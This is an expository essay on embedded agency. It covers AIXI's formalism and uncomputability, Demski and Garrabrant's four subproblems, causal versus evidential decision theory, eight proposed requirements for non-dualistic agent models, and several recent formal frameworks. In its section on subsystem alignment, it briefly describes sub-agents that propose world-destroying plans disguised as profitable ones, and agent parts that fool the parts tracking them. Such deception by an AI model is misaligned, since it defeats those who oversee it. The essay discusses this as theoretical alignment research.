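# Embedded agency: why the theory is immature and what an agent model without dualism would need

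## What a dualistic agent model assumes

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of some goal. Chess programs, people and space probes are all agents in this sense. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Such agents are smaller than that world, are made of the same material, and can be changed by it. Most formal models leave all of this out. They separate the agent from its environment and connect the two only through fixed inputs and outputs. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call such a model dualistic. In a dualistic model, the agent's actions are the only thing about it that affects the environment.

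"Dualism" here is a property of formal models, not the doctrine in the philosophy of mind that mind and matter are different substances. A researcher who is certain that brains are made only of atoms can still write down a dualistic model. Such models are often accurate. For example, a chess program is not on the board, and its opponent's moves cannot alter its code. Everitt and colleagues think the assumption is ubiquitous in AI research because it holds for chess, Go and video games. It fails for a machine that has to check, repair or upgrade itself, and their examples are distant space probes and robots in places that would kill a person.

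### Histories, policies and expected reward

In these models, the agent and the environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that determines the next action from any history.

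*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines an environment as a function $\nu(e \,\|\, a)$ that takes a string of actions $a$ and returns probabilities for strings of percepts $e$. The double bar distinguishes this function from ordinary conditional probability, which is written with a single bar and calculated from joint probabilities of actions and percepts. The function $\nu$ assigns no probabilities to actions, which are supplied from outside, and the model contains nothing about where they come from.

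An agent that does not know its environment can assign probabilities to a set of candidate environments, called its hypothesis class, and update them by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the new observation under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose an agent faces a machine with two buttons and will live for two cycles, pressing one button in each. The right button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if the machine is of a good type and 0.2 if it is of a bad type. The agent initially considers the two types equally likely. Expected reward is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so a single press of either button has an expected reward of 0.5. If the agent presses left first and gets the reward, the probability of the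 good type rises to 0.8, and a second left press has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first press gives nothing, that probability falls to 0.2 and the expected reward of pressing left again is 0.32, so the agent switches to the right button for 0.5. Starting left therefore has a total expected reward of 0.5 + ½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.09, compared with 1.00 for starting right, and the difference of 0.09 is the value of the information gained from the first press.

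In this calculation, the agent updates its beliefs about the machine from the payment, never from the press itself. An agent built this way does not treat its own inclination to press left as evidence about the machine, because in the model nothing about the machine could have caused that inclination.

### AIXI, term by term

AIXI is roughly this procedure with the hypothesis class enlarged to every computable environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it by joining two theories. Sequential decision theory solves the planning problem when the true probabilities are known; Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, solves the prediction problem when they are not. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. It is easier to follow as two, with $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$ (observation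 $o_i$ and reward $r_i$), and $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for whole strings of actions and percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m]\; \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

The first line adds up the weights of candidate environments, and the second does the planning.

- $q$ is a program, and every program counts as a candidate environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_{1:m})$ is the string of percepts that $q$ prints when someone feeds it the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
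- The condition under the sum in the first line keeps only the programs whose output matches the percepts. For cycles before the present one, $k$, those percepts are already on record, so a program that got any of them wrong has dropped out. This is Bayesian updating with hypotheses that are either right or dead. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.
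- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much, so simple worlds start out likelier. (The weights do not add up to one. This is harmless, because dividing the score of every option by the same total leaves the best option where it was.)
- $[r_k + \dots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's lifetime.
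- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ are the planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, each $\max$ picks the best action in reply, and they alternate in the order of time, just as in the case of the two buttons. The leading $\arg\max$ returns the winning action instead of its score.

The programs $q$ receive AIXI's actions as input, and none of them has to contain the process that computes those actions. The later $\max$ operators represent AIXI's future choices, and the formula assumes that AIXI will keep maximising, no matter what happens in $q$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original agent as a Cartesian dualist because its actions adapt to its percepts, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Evaluating the formula also takes no time or memory from the environment.

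A dualistic model treats even the agent's death as an event in the environment. Leike and Hutter allow environments whose probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one, and they informally interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends. In one of their examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward ε once and the environment continues forever. An agent that knows this environment and plans by the original definition of value chooses ε, because that definition only counts rewards in histories that continue forever. Under their revised definition, which counts every reward received, the agent chooses 1. Neither definition distinguishes a robot being crushed from the universe ending, because either event simply stops the percepts.

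Hutter imagined an AIXI brain in a humanoid robot, released into society, with its battery level as part of the reward. He called the question of how it would behave essentially unexplored. In AIXI's formula, the battery level is just another number in the percept, and nothing connects it to the computer that is supposed to evaluate the formula.

None of this makes AIXI a bad theory of dualistic agents. Hutter reports that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound of universal intelligence, a measure that averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. One of its working approximations learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But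 the dualistic assumption is true in these games, so these results are little evidence about the robot.

### Why AIXI is harder to compute than its worlds

Three grades of computability come up throughout this literature. A function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested precision and then stop. It is lower semicomputable, or approximable from below, if a program can print rising estimates that converge to the true value, though nobody can tell at any point how much further they will rise. The probability that a randomly typed program prints a given string is lower semicomputable, because running more programs for longer can only add to the programs known to print it.

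A function is limit-computable if an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the true value, though they may overshoot it along the way. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that one can interrupt at any time for a preliminary answer, without learning how good that answer is. A ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers is a typical case, because the estimates of the numerator and denominator both increase, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall.

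The environments in AIXI's hypothesis class are lower semicomputable. AIXI's forecasts are ratios of the kind just described, and it must also pick the best action, which is a problem when actions tie. Better and better approximations eventually show which of two different numbers is larger, but they never confirm that two numbers are exactly equal. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in a 2012 survey, but Leike and Hutter later showed that under the original infinite-horizon definition it is not, at least for some choices of the machine $U$. Under their revised definition of value, an agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best value is limit-computable.

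AIXI's environments are programs, but Leike and Hutter have a short proof that no version of AIXI is computable. The proof puts a copy of the agent into the environment. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program predicts and 1 in every cycle from the first departure onwards. This environment is also a program, so AIXI gives it some positive initial weight *w*, and the weight never falls below *w* because the environment has predicted every percept correctly. AIXI learns to forecast accurately along the path it actually follows, so its expected reward there sinks towards 0 and eventually below *w*. Departing is worth at least *w*, because it yields the maximum reward of 1 in an environment with at least that weight. An agent that always takes the best action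 would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts everything it does, so no such program exists.

A world that contains AIXI is thus not among the worlds AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to a world with two such agents. If one AIXI's environment includes another AIXI, that environment is not lower semicomputable, so it falls outside the hypothesis class, and guarantees that depend on realizability (the assumption that the true world is in the class) no longer apply. A computable approximation removes the uncomputability but does not by itself remove the dualism. The Pacman player, for example, runs on an ordinary computer and still treats its own moves as inputs that have no cause.

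### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the best-known account of what is missing. Its authors are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The paper contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he always knows what a given game would do with a given input. He does not have to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game.

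Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, and the action she takes is itself a fact about the environment. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it would mean for that action to be better than the others. Her mind is too small to hold an accurate, detailed model of the world. She can also change how she thinks, which raises the question of how she could know that a change will help and will leave her goals intact.

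AIXI is a theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant say that they want the same quality of understanding for Emmy. (Alexei is of course dualistic only relative to the game. Somebody could walk into the room and unplug the console.) They list four properties of embedded agents, which

- do not have well-defined input and output channels;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
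- consist of parts similar to the environment.

The four properties overlap, and Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating them as separate. For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. Demski and Garrabrant derive four subproblems from these properties and regard the subproblems, too, as aspects of a single problem.

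The problem in **decision theory** is how an embedded agent can choose at all. The usual method, $\arg\max$, needs a function from actions to rewards, which an embedded agent lacks. One open problem is how the agent can reason about what would happen if it took action B when it can prove that it will take action A. Another is what it should do in a world that contains copies of it or reliable predictions of its behavior.

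**Embedded world-models** are good enough to act on but small enough to fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Such an agent has to be uncertain about logic and mathematics as well as facts, because it has no time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. It needs models at several levels of detail and a way to move between them. It may also discover that the concepts it used to define its goal do not match the world, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis.

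**Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The first agent has power over the successor because it decides what to build, but the successor also has power because it is far more intelligent. The successor must respect the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". A single agent that learns over time faces the same difficulty, because its later self is in the successor's position.

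**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a sub-agent whose only task is to make money, and the sub-agent might propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. Such a sub-agent can also arise unintentionally, because a search through any space rich enough to contain agents may turn one up.

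### Two rules for choosing

Philosophers argued over two rules for ranking actions long before anyone wrote about embedded agents, and those rules recur in most later proposals.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause. It weights each outcome $e$ by $P(e \mid do(a))$, the probability of $e$ if the agent intervened to perform action $a$, and does not change beliefs about anything the action cannot affect.

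Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken them. It weights each outcome by the ordinary conditional probability $P(e \mid a)$, so the action counts as evidence even about things it cannot affect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference between causal and evidential agents as one between efficacy and auspiciousness. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures may be a way of procrastinating and also evidence that the air in the room is bad. An evidential agent, unlike a causal one, counts the bad air as a reason not to look at the pictures.

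The disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory hardly arises in a dualistic model. Let $s$ be some hidden fact about the environment, such as the air quality. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of $s$ given the action, $P(s \mid a)$, while causal decision theory uses $P(s)$. If actions come from outside the environment, nothing hidden in it can influence them, so the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree. They can disagree only when the environment influences what the agent does, as it normally does for an embedded agent.

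### How the idea developed

Working in the AIXI research tradition, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, what they present as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. In their framework, the environment computes the agent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) reused the term "space-time embedded intelligence" in the title of their paper, *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

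The same two researchers, Soares and Fallenstein, then wrote MIRI's research agenda. MIRI announced it in December 2014, along with six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, and in 2016 gave it its current title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its chapter on reliable agent designs has four headings: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. All four also appear in Demski and Garrabrant's scheme, with Vingean reflection under delegation. The agenda has no separate heading for subsystem alignment.

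Demski and Garrabrant published their account as a series of illustrated posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, and most later work uses their vocabulary. The mathematics has developed more slowly. The most direct way to embed AIXI is to use one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter still called that approach seriously neglected in 2025. Researchers widely call the theory of embedded agency pre-paradigmatic, meaning that the field has no agreed set of problems, methods and model solutions. Pace and Noosphere89 describe it more mildly in *Embedded Agency*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, as "not a fully formalized research agenda".

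## Listing what a non-dualistic model must capture

Demski and Garrabrant's four properties describe embedded agents but give no criteria for deciding when a model of one is complete. The eight requirements below provide those criteria, each with a test that a proposed model can pass or fail. They break the four properties into smaller parts and add two conditions, one on the agent's hypothesis class and one on whether the model is useful.

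1. The agent's computation is a process in the world, and the world can alter it. To test a model, take two agents that send the same actions but compute them differently, and see whether the model can give them different outcomes. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, has a case where it should. An agent may take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very expensive computation. A thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. A dualistic environment receives the agent's actions and nothing else, so the heat of its thinking has no way in.

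2. The agent has less capacity than the world. A model passes if the agent can give some probability to a world that takes more computation than the agent can perform. Cutting Solomonoff induction down to size does not achieve this. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most *t* steps per turn. Working through them all takes the predictor more than *t* steps per turn, so any world that contains the predictor also needs more than *t*. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence.

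3. The agent and its environment together form a universe that is in the agent's own hypothesis class. A universe, in this sense, is a joint description that gives probabilities for actions as well as percepts. The test is to run the agent in each environment it considers possible and check that it gave the resulting universe some probability beforehand.

4. The agent can compare options although it takes only one. The standard test is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can predict its own behavior chooses between five dollars and ten. If it is certain to take one of them, the other has probability zero, and a conditional probability given an event of probability zero is 0/0. A model passes if the agent takes the ten because ten is more.

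5. The world may hold copies and predictors of the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. A model should be able to represent the version in which the players run the same program, so that their choices match. (It need not recommend cooperation.) Predictors add a difficulty because people can act on a prediction. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping an unfinished road while the builders read the map and build so as to prove it wrong.

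6. The agent can assess changes to itself and its successors. Offer the agent a successor so much more intelligent that the agent cannot foresee its actions, and see whether the model gives the agent any grounds for accepting or refusing. People manage something like this when they plan the route to a new city and leave the individual steps to their later selves. A model in which the agent must predict every action only works for successors that are no cleverer than the agent.

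7. The agent has parts, which may conflict. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, one part of an agent forms beliefs and another part uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may fool the first instead of doing well. A model passes if it can represent this fault. A policy that is a single function from histories to actions has no parts that could conflict.

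8. The model is strong enough to tell good agents from bad. Give it two agents and see whether it ranks them, and whether the ranking comes from the model or from beliefs that its user had to bring along.

AIXI passes the fourth and eighth tests and fails the rest. It passes the fourth because its dualism treats actions as inputs from outside the world, which makes them easy to compare. Its pass on the eighth depends on the choice of the universal machine $U$, which sets each program's initial weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts that some choices make AIXI start out nearly certain that any departure from one arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy earns a reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and never finds out that it was wrong.

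A model can satisfy both the capacity and hypothesis-class requirements if holding a hypothesis means having a description of a world, without having worked out what it implies. An agent smaller than the world could then still have the world in its hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, which may not take much space, and still be able to work out only a few of the consequences. Not knowing the rest is a serious drawback, because a Bayesian agent in the usual sense knows everything that follows from its beliefs and needs those consequences to update.

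### An exact version of the hypothesis-class requirement

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, who wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, turn the hypothesis-class requirement into mathematics in an appendix. They look for a class of policies $\mathcal{M}_{pol}$, a class of environments $\mathcal{M}_{env}$ and a class of universes $\mathcal{M}_{uni}$, each of them countable, together with a prior $w$ that gives every universe $\lambda$ an initial weight $w(\lambda)$. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ form a universe when they interact:

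$$\nu^{\pi}(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i \mid a_1e_1\dots a_{i-1}e_{i-1})\;\nu(e_i \mid a_1e_1\dots a_{i-1}e_{i-1}a_i)$$

The probability of a history is thus the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. Meulemans and colleagues set five conditions:

- $\mathcal{M}_{pol}$ contains every computable policy.
- $\mathcal{M}_{env}$ contains every computable environment.
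- $\mathcal{M}_{uni}$ contains every computable universe.
- Whenever $\pi$ is in $\mathcal{M}_{pol}$ and $\nu$ is in $\mathcal{M}_{env}$, the universe $\nu^{\pi}$ is in $\mathcal{M}_{uni}$.
- $\mathcal{M}_{pol}$ contains an ideal agent $\pi^*$, which plans using the weighted average of all the universes, $\rho=\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda)\,\lambda$.

Suppose $\pi^*$ acts in an environment $\nu$ from the class. Since $\pi^*$ is one of the policies, $\nu^{\pi^*}$ is one of the universes, and the agent's prior gives it positive weight. The agent's predictions, including those of its own actions, then converge to the true probabilities.

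Each of these conditions is easy to satisfy alone, but they are hard to satisfy together because $\pi^*$ is defined in terms of the classes that must contain it. If the classes contain only computable policies and universes, $\rho$ is an average over all computable universes. No program can calculate that average, so $\pi^*$ may fall outside $\mathcal{M}_{pol}$. Adding $\pi^*$ to $\mathcal{M}_{pol}$ creates new interactions that must be added to $\mathcal{M}_{uni}$, which changes $\rho$ and therefore $\pi^*$. A solution is a set of classes that already contain everything this process would add.

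AIXI does not get as far as this difficulty, because it spreads its weights over environments and has no class of universes. It is also too hard to compute to appear in any of its environments. Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, uses the class of all lower semicomputable universes, and its average $\rho$ is lower semicomputable too. But to plan, the agent needs the probability of the next percept given the history and an action, which is a ratio of two values of $\rho$ and need not be lower semicomputable. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable either, though they do not prove it. If so, joint AIXI and an ordinary computable environment may together form a universe to which joint AIXI gave no probability. Wyeth and Hutter used joint AIXI to study how embedding fails and did not offer it as a remedy.

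A longer version of the conditions covers worlds with several agents. It adds that filling some of the places in a multi-agent environment with policies from the class must leave an environment that is also in the class. One agent's environment can then contain other agents that are as capable as it is. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, filling the second player's place with policy $\pi$ gives an environment for the first player, and letting $\pi$ act there too gives a universe in which both players run $\pi$. A prior that puts almost all its weight on such universes represents a player who is nearly certain of facing a copy.

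The conditions therefore make the hypothesis-class requirement precise, and much of the requirement about copies. Meulemans and colleagues build a theory that meets the conditions using a reflective oracle (a device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it) or something similar. They say they did not try to cover all of embedded agency, and they note that the conditions do not allow for changes to the agent's policy, whether by the agent or the environment. This omission leaves out half of the first requirement and most of the sixth. They describe safe self-modification as a significant open challenge.

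The form of the conditions leaves two further gaps. A policy is still a single function, so the agent has no parts, and the conditions don't require the agent to be smaller than its world. The ideal agent in the theory is uncomputable, as are some of the universes that agent considers. A theory could satisfy all the conditions and still fail four of the eight tests.

### Whether the theory must describe something that could run

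Demski and Garrabrant defend the study of uncomputable agents, which programmers may find beside the point because nobody can run them. They imagine a programmer complaining that a theorist's abstract model would take far too much computation to run. The theorist answers that nobody was ever going to run it, and that its purpose is to explain something that also matters in programs people do want to run. Soares largely agrees. He expects an exact account of learning from inside the world to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable, but he wants one as a standard for judging practical programs.

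The history of Solomonoff induction supports their view. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, yet the problem it solves became the basis of algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Demski and Garrabrant concede to the programmer that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. AIXI succeeds by updating a set of hypotheses that includes the true world, and it can teach us about real agents that do this approximately. But they think an embedded agent also has to solve several problems of a different kind, which no approximation to AIXI would address.

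Wyeth and Hutter, for example, think highly of a version of AIXI that consults a reflective oracle, because it is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. But it has unlimited computing power, so they cannot tell how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable. Presumably an agent that already works out every consequence of its beliefs has no use for a faster processor. The idealisation therefore removes what the sixth requirement is about.

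The theorist's reply therefore works, but only for idealisations that preserve the problem. Theorists may use uncomputable functions to describe an agent, as long as that agent is smaller than its world. How much of the result carries over to real programs is a separate question. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation of their own agent to violate the condition that the true universe is in the hypothesis class, and they do not know whether its performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

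### Whether a very general model says enough

A model can also avoid dualism by assuming almost nothing. In the most extreme of Orseau and Ring's models, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Anything that can happen to bits can happen to this agent, so the model meets the first requirement about as fully as any model could. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes too few assumptions to convince them that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

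Soares offers a way to make this complaint more exact. To state a learning problem fully, one has to specify which environments are possible, how to score an agent in each of them, and how much weight each environment gets. Solomonoff's problem has all three. The environments are the programs $M$ that print bits. The score $S_M(A)$ of a predictor $A$ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that $A$ gave to the bits $M$ actually printed. The weights are the same as AIXI's, with $\langle M\rangle$ for the length of $M$ in bits:

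$$SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

This formula is enough to rank any two predictors, provided the sums converge, and nobody has to supply an opinion about the world first.

All three parts are unresolved for an embedded agent. Most programs do not contain the agent, so scoring it on all of them would be strange, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an agent. The set of environments should also include the real one, and Soares warns against simply trusting present-day physics to describe it, since the world looked Newtonian to earlier scientists. It is unclear whether the score should credit an embedded agent for building new sensors or changing its surroundings to make them easier to predict. For example, an agent that covered its own camera would predict its images perfectly. The weights should favor simple worlds, but that requires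 a measure of simplicity for whatever the possible worlds turn out to be.

Orseau and Ring's measure of intelligence requires the user to supply a probability distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, and Soares concludes that it sheds little light on how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant object that the measure defines an agent's intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer who chooses which agent to put into reality by thinking about reality from outside, which an embedded agent cannot do.

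The measure still has some content despite these objections. Soares grants that it characterises the problem people face when they build an embedded agent, and it ranks the candidates once those people have supplied their beliefs. It passes the first half of the eighth test but fails the second, because everything it implies about which agents do well in which worlds comes from those beliefs. The obvious way to get more out of such a model is to put assumptions back, such as a fixed place where percepts reach the agent or a part of the world that always counts as the agent, but each of these makes the model a little more dualistic.

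## Drawing a boundary around the agent, or doing without one

A modeller must decide early whether to mark off part of the world as the agent. A boundary is a division of the world into agent and environment, and the channels that connect them. Dualistic models start with a boundary. Researchers who want to avoid dualism have tried letting the world compute the agent with no lasting boundary, deriving a boundary from the world's local rules, drawing many boundaries in the same world, and searching a given system for agents.

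### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring build their model by taking an ordinary agent and moving it into the environment piece by piece. They begin with Shane Legg's measure of universal intelligence, which gives AIXI the highest score of any agent, even though a machine following AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* avoids this problem by ranking only the programs that a particular computer can run. At each step, a program has a fixed amount of time, such as a hundredth of a second, to produce an action. If it doesn't, a default action takes effect. Orseau and Ring combine the two measures and let the program rewrite itself by outputting both an action and the program that will run next at each step.

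This agent still has a private memory. In the *space-embedded* version, its code and memory are in the environment. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment may return a different one to run. No agent can then do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1. A dualistic environment could not do this, because it has to treat two agents alike if they act alike.

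A separate machine with unlimited power still does the space-embedded agent's thinking and delivers the results instantly. The *space-time-embedded* version removes that machine, so the environment computes the agent as well as storing it. Nobody has to set a time limit any more, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The best agent is now

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

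Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's bits at step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of that content given the content at earlier steps. The utility function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains every initial program of at most $\tilde l$ bits, where $\tilde l$ is the most code the programmers are willing to write. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

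Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its designer chooses their initial pattern. Part of the pattern is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside and destroy it. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. To keep its heart alive that long, the agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

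This agent meets the first requirement and can also, in principle, predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code, which AIXI has no way to express. Self-reference needs no special treatment. An embedded agent affects the world just by working out what its actions would do, but Orseau and Ring score each possible agent by how well it does in the end, regardless of how it handles this effect.

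However, the boundary holds only at the first step. After that, the pattern may spread or drift away from its original cells, and $\pi_t$ is just the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. Orseau and Ring list questions that people can discuss using their framework, such as where the agent ends and what it means for the agent to die, but do not answer them.

The equation also contains only one $\arg\max$, over initial programs, whereas AIXI picks a best action in every cycle. Orseau and Ring accept that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, but then a full description of the world already includes what the programmers will write. Comparing two initial programs requires changing the program while holding the rest of the world fixed, which treats the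 programmers' choice as an input from outside. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to a designer who thinks about reality from outside therefore still applies, because the dualism has only moved from the agent to its designers. Engineers may find this tolerable, since they do choose the program before it runs. But an agent that has to design its own successor is a programmer inside the world, and the equation does not help it choose.

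### Deriving a boundary from local rules

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, keep a boundary but derive it from how the world works. They start from the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent in such a world may be unable to store the best fixed policy, and does better if it keeps adapting. Earlier work on this idea imposed limits by hand, for example on the agent's memory. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such limits ad hoc and want them to follow from the agent being inside the world.

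Their worlds are *universal-local environments*. Universal means that the world can simulate any algorithm, and local means that the same rule applies everywhere and uses only a finite neighborhood. The Game of Life has both properties. A cell's next state depends on the 3 × 3 block around it, and its state after two steps depends on the 5 × 5 block. Every finite region therefore has a boundary, which consists of the outside cells that can affect it within a given number of steps. For a 10 × 10 block, the boundary is the surrounding ring of 44 cells for one step, or the two surrounding rings, 96 cells in total, for two steps.

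An *embedded automaton* is an agent in such a world. It has a set of internal cells $\Theta$, a set of input cells $X$ and a set of output cells $Y$. One function gives its next internal state and another gives its output, and the world's own rule carries out both. The main theorem applies if, for some number of steps $k$, the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells:

$$b^k(\Theta)=X$$

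Anything that changes the inside within $k$ steps then has to come through the inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton's surroundings form a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent sees only part of the state. The automaton behaves like a policy with a memory. The usual dualistic picture of reinforcement learning can therefore be derived for certain regions of a world whose rules contain no dualism.

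Suppose the 10 × 10 block has an "eye" of five cells on its left side, and the modeller counts only those as inputs. A glider that hits the block from the right changes its inside without passing through the eye, so the condition fails. The condition holds if all 44 cells count as inputs. But then a glider that wrecks the block counts as an observation, and the wreckage counts as the automaton's updated state, so nothing in the model distinguishes learning from damage.

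The local rules also do not determine which region is the agent, because an empty patch of the grid has a boundary just as a block with a heart does. And $\Theta$, which is meant to be the agent, is a fixed set of positions, so an agent that moves like a glider soon leaves it.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the automaton's capacity can never exceed the size of its internal state space. A block of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible states. If its inputs stay constant, it must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat itself. The world has no such limit, so some behavior is always out of the automaton's reach, however large it is. Embedding also gives the automaton a minimum size, so it cannot read or write the world in arbitrarily fine detail, and means that each step of its computation may take several steps of the world. These results establish that the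 agent is smaller than its world. To meet the second requirement, the agent must also be able to give such a world some probability, but an automaton as defined here need not have any beliefs.

#### A measure of continual adaptation

The paper also proposes a goal for such agents, called *interactivity*. Let $b$ stand for the agent's behavior, meaning its inputs and outputs together, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

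$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

This score is the number of bits that knowing an agent's past saves in describing its future. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero because its future is simple to describe even without its past. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores about zero because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires behavior that is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the maximum score rises with the agent's capacity.

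They describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative thesis. One reason for caution is that an automaton can score highly on interactivity just by repeating itself. Suppose it stores a random string of 1,000 bits and prints it over and over, while nothing around it changes. Describing the next 1,000 bits from scratch takes about 1,000 bits, but describing them given the past takes almost none, so the automaton scores close to 1,000.

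Since nobody can compute $K$ in general, the experiments use prediction errors. The agent has a predictor of its own future behavior. The agent's score is the predictor's total squared error over a planned sequence with its parameters frozen, minus its total squared error when it keeps learning during the sequence. This version handles recordings better, because once the predictor has fully learned a recording, further learning doesn't reduce its error.

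The experiments involve no outside world. A policy network takes its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produces the next one, while a linear predictor predicts the sequence. The planned sequences are 10 steps long, and the networks have at most four layers. A network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, soon lost its interactivity and produced actions with no predictable structure. A deep linear network, which has no such units, sustained its interactivity. Its actions resembled a changing wave that a fixed linear predictor could follow briefly but only a learning one could keep following. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and deepening it helped a lot but also made its interactivity fluctuate more.

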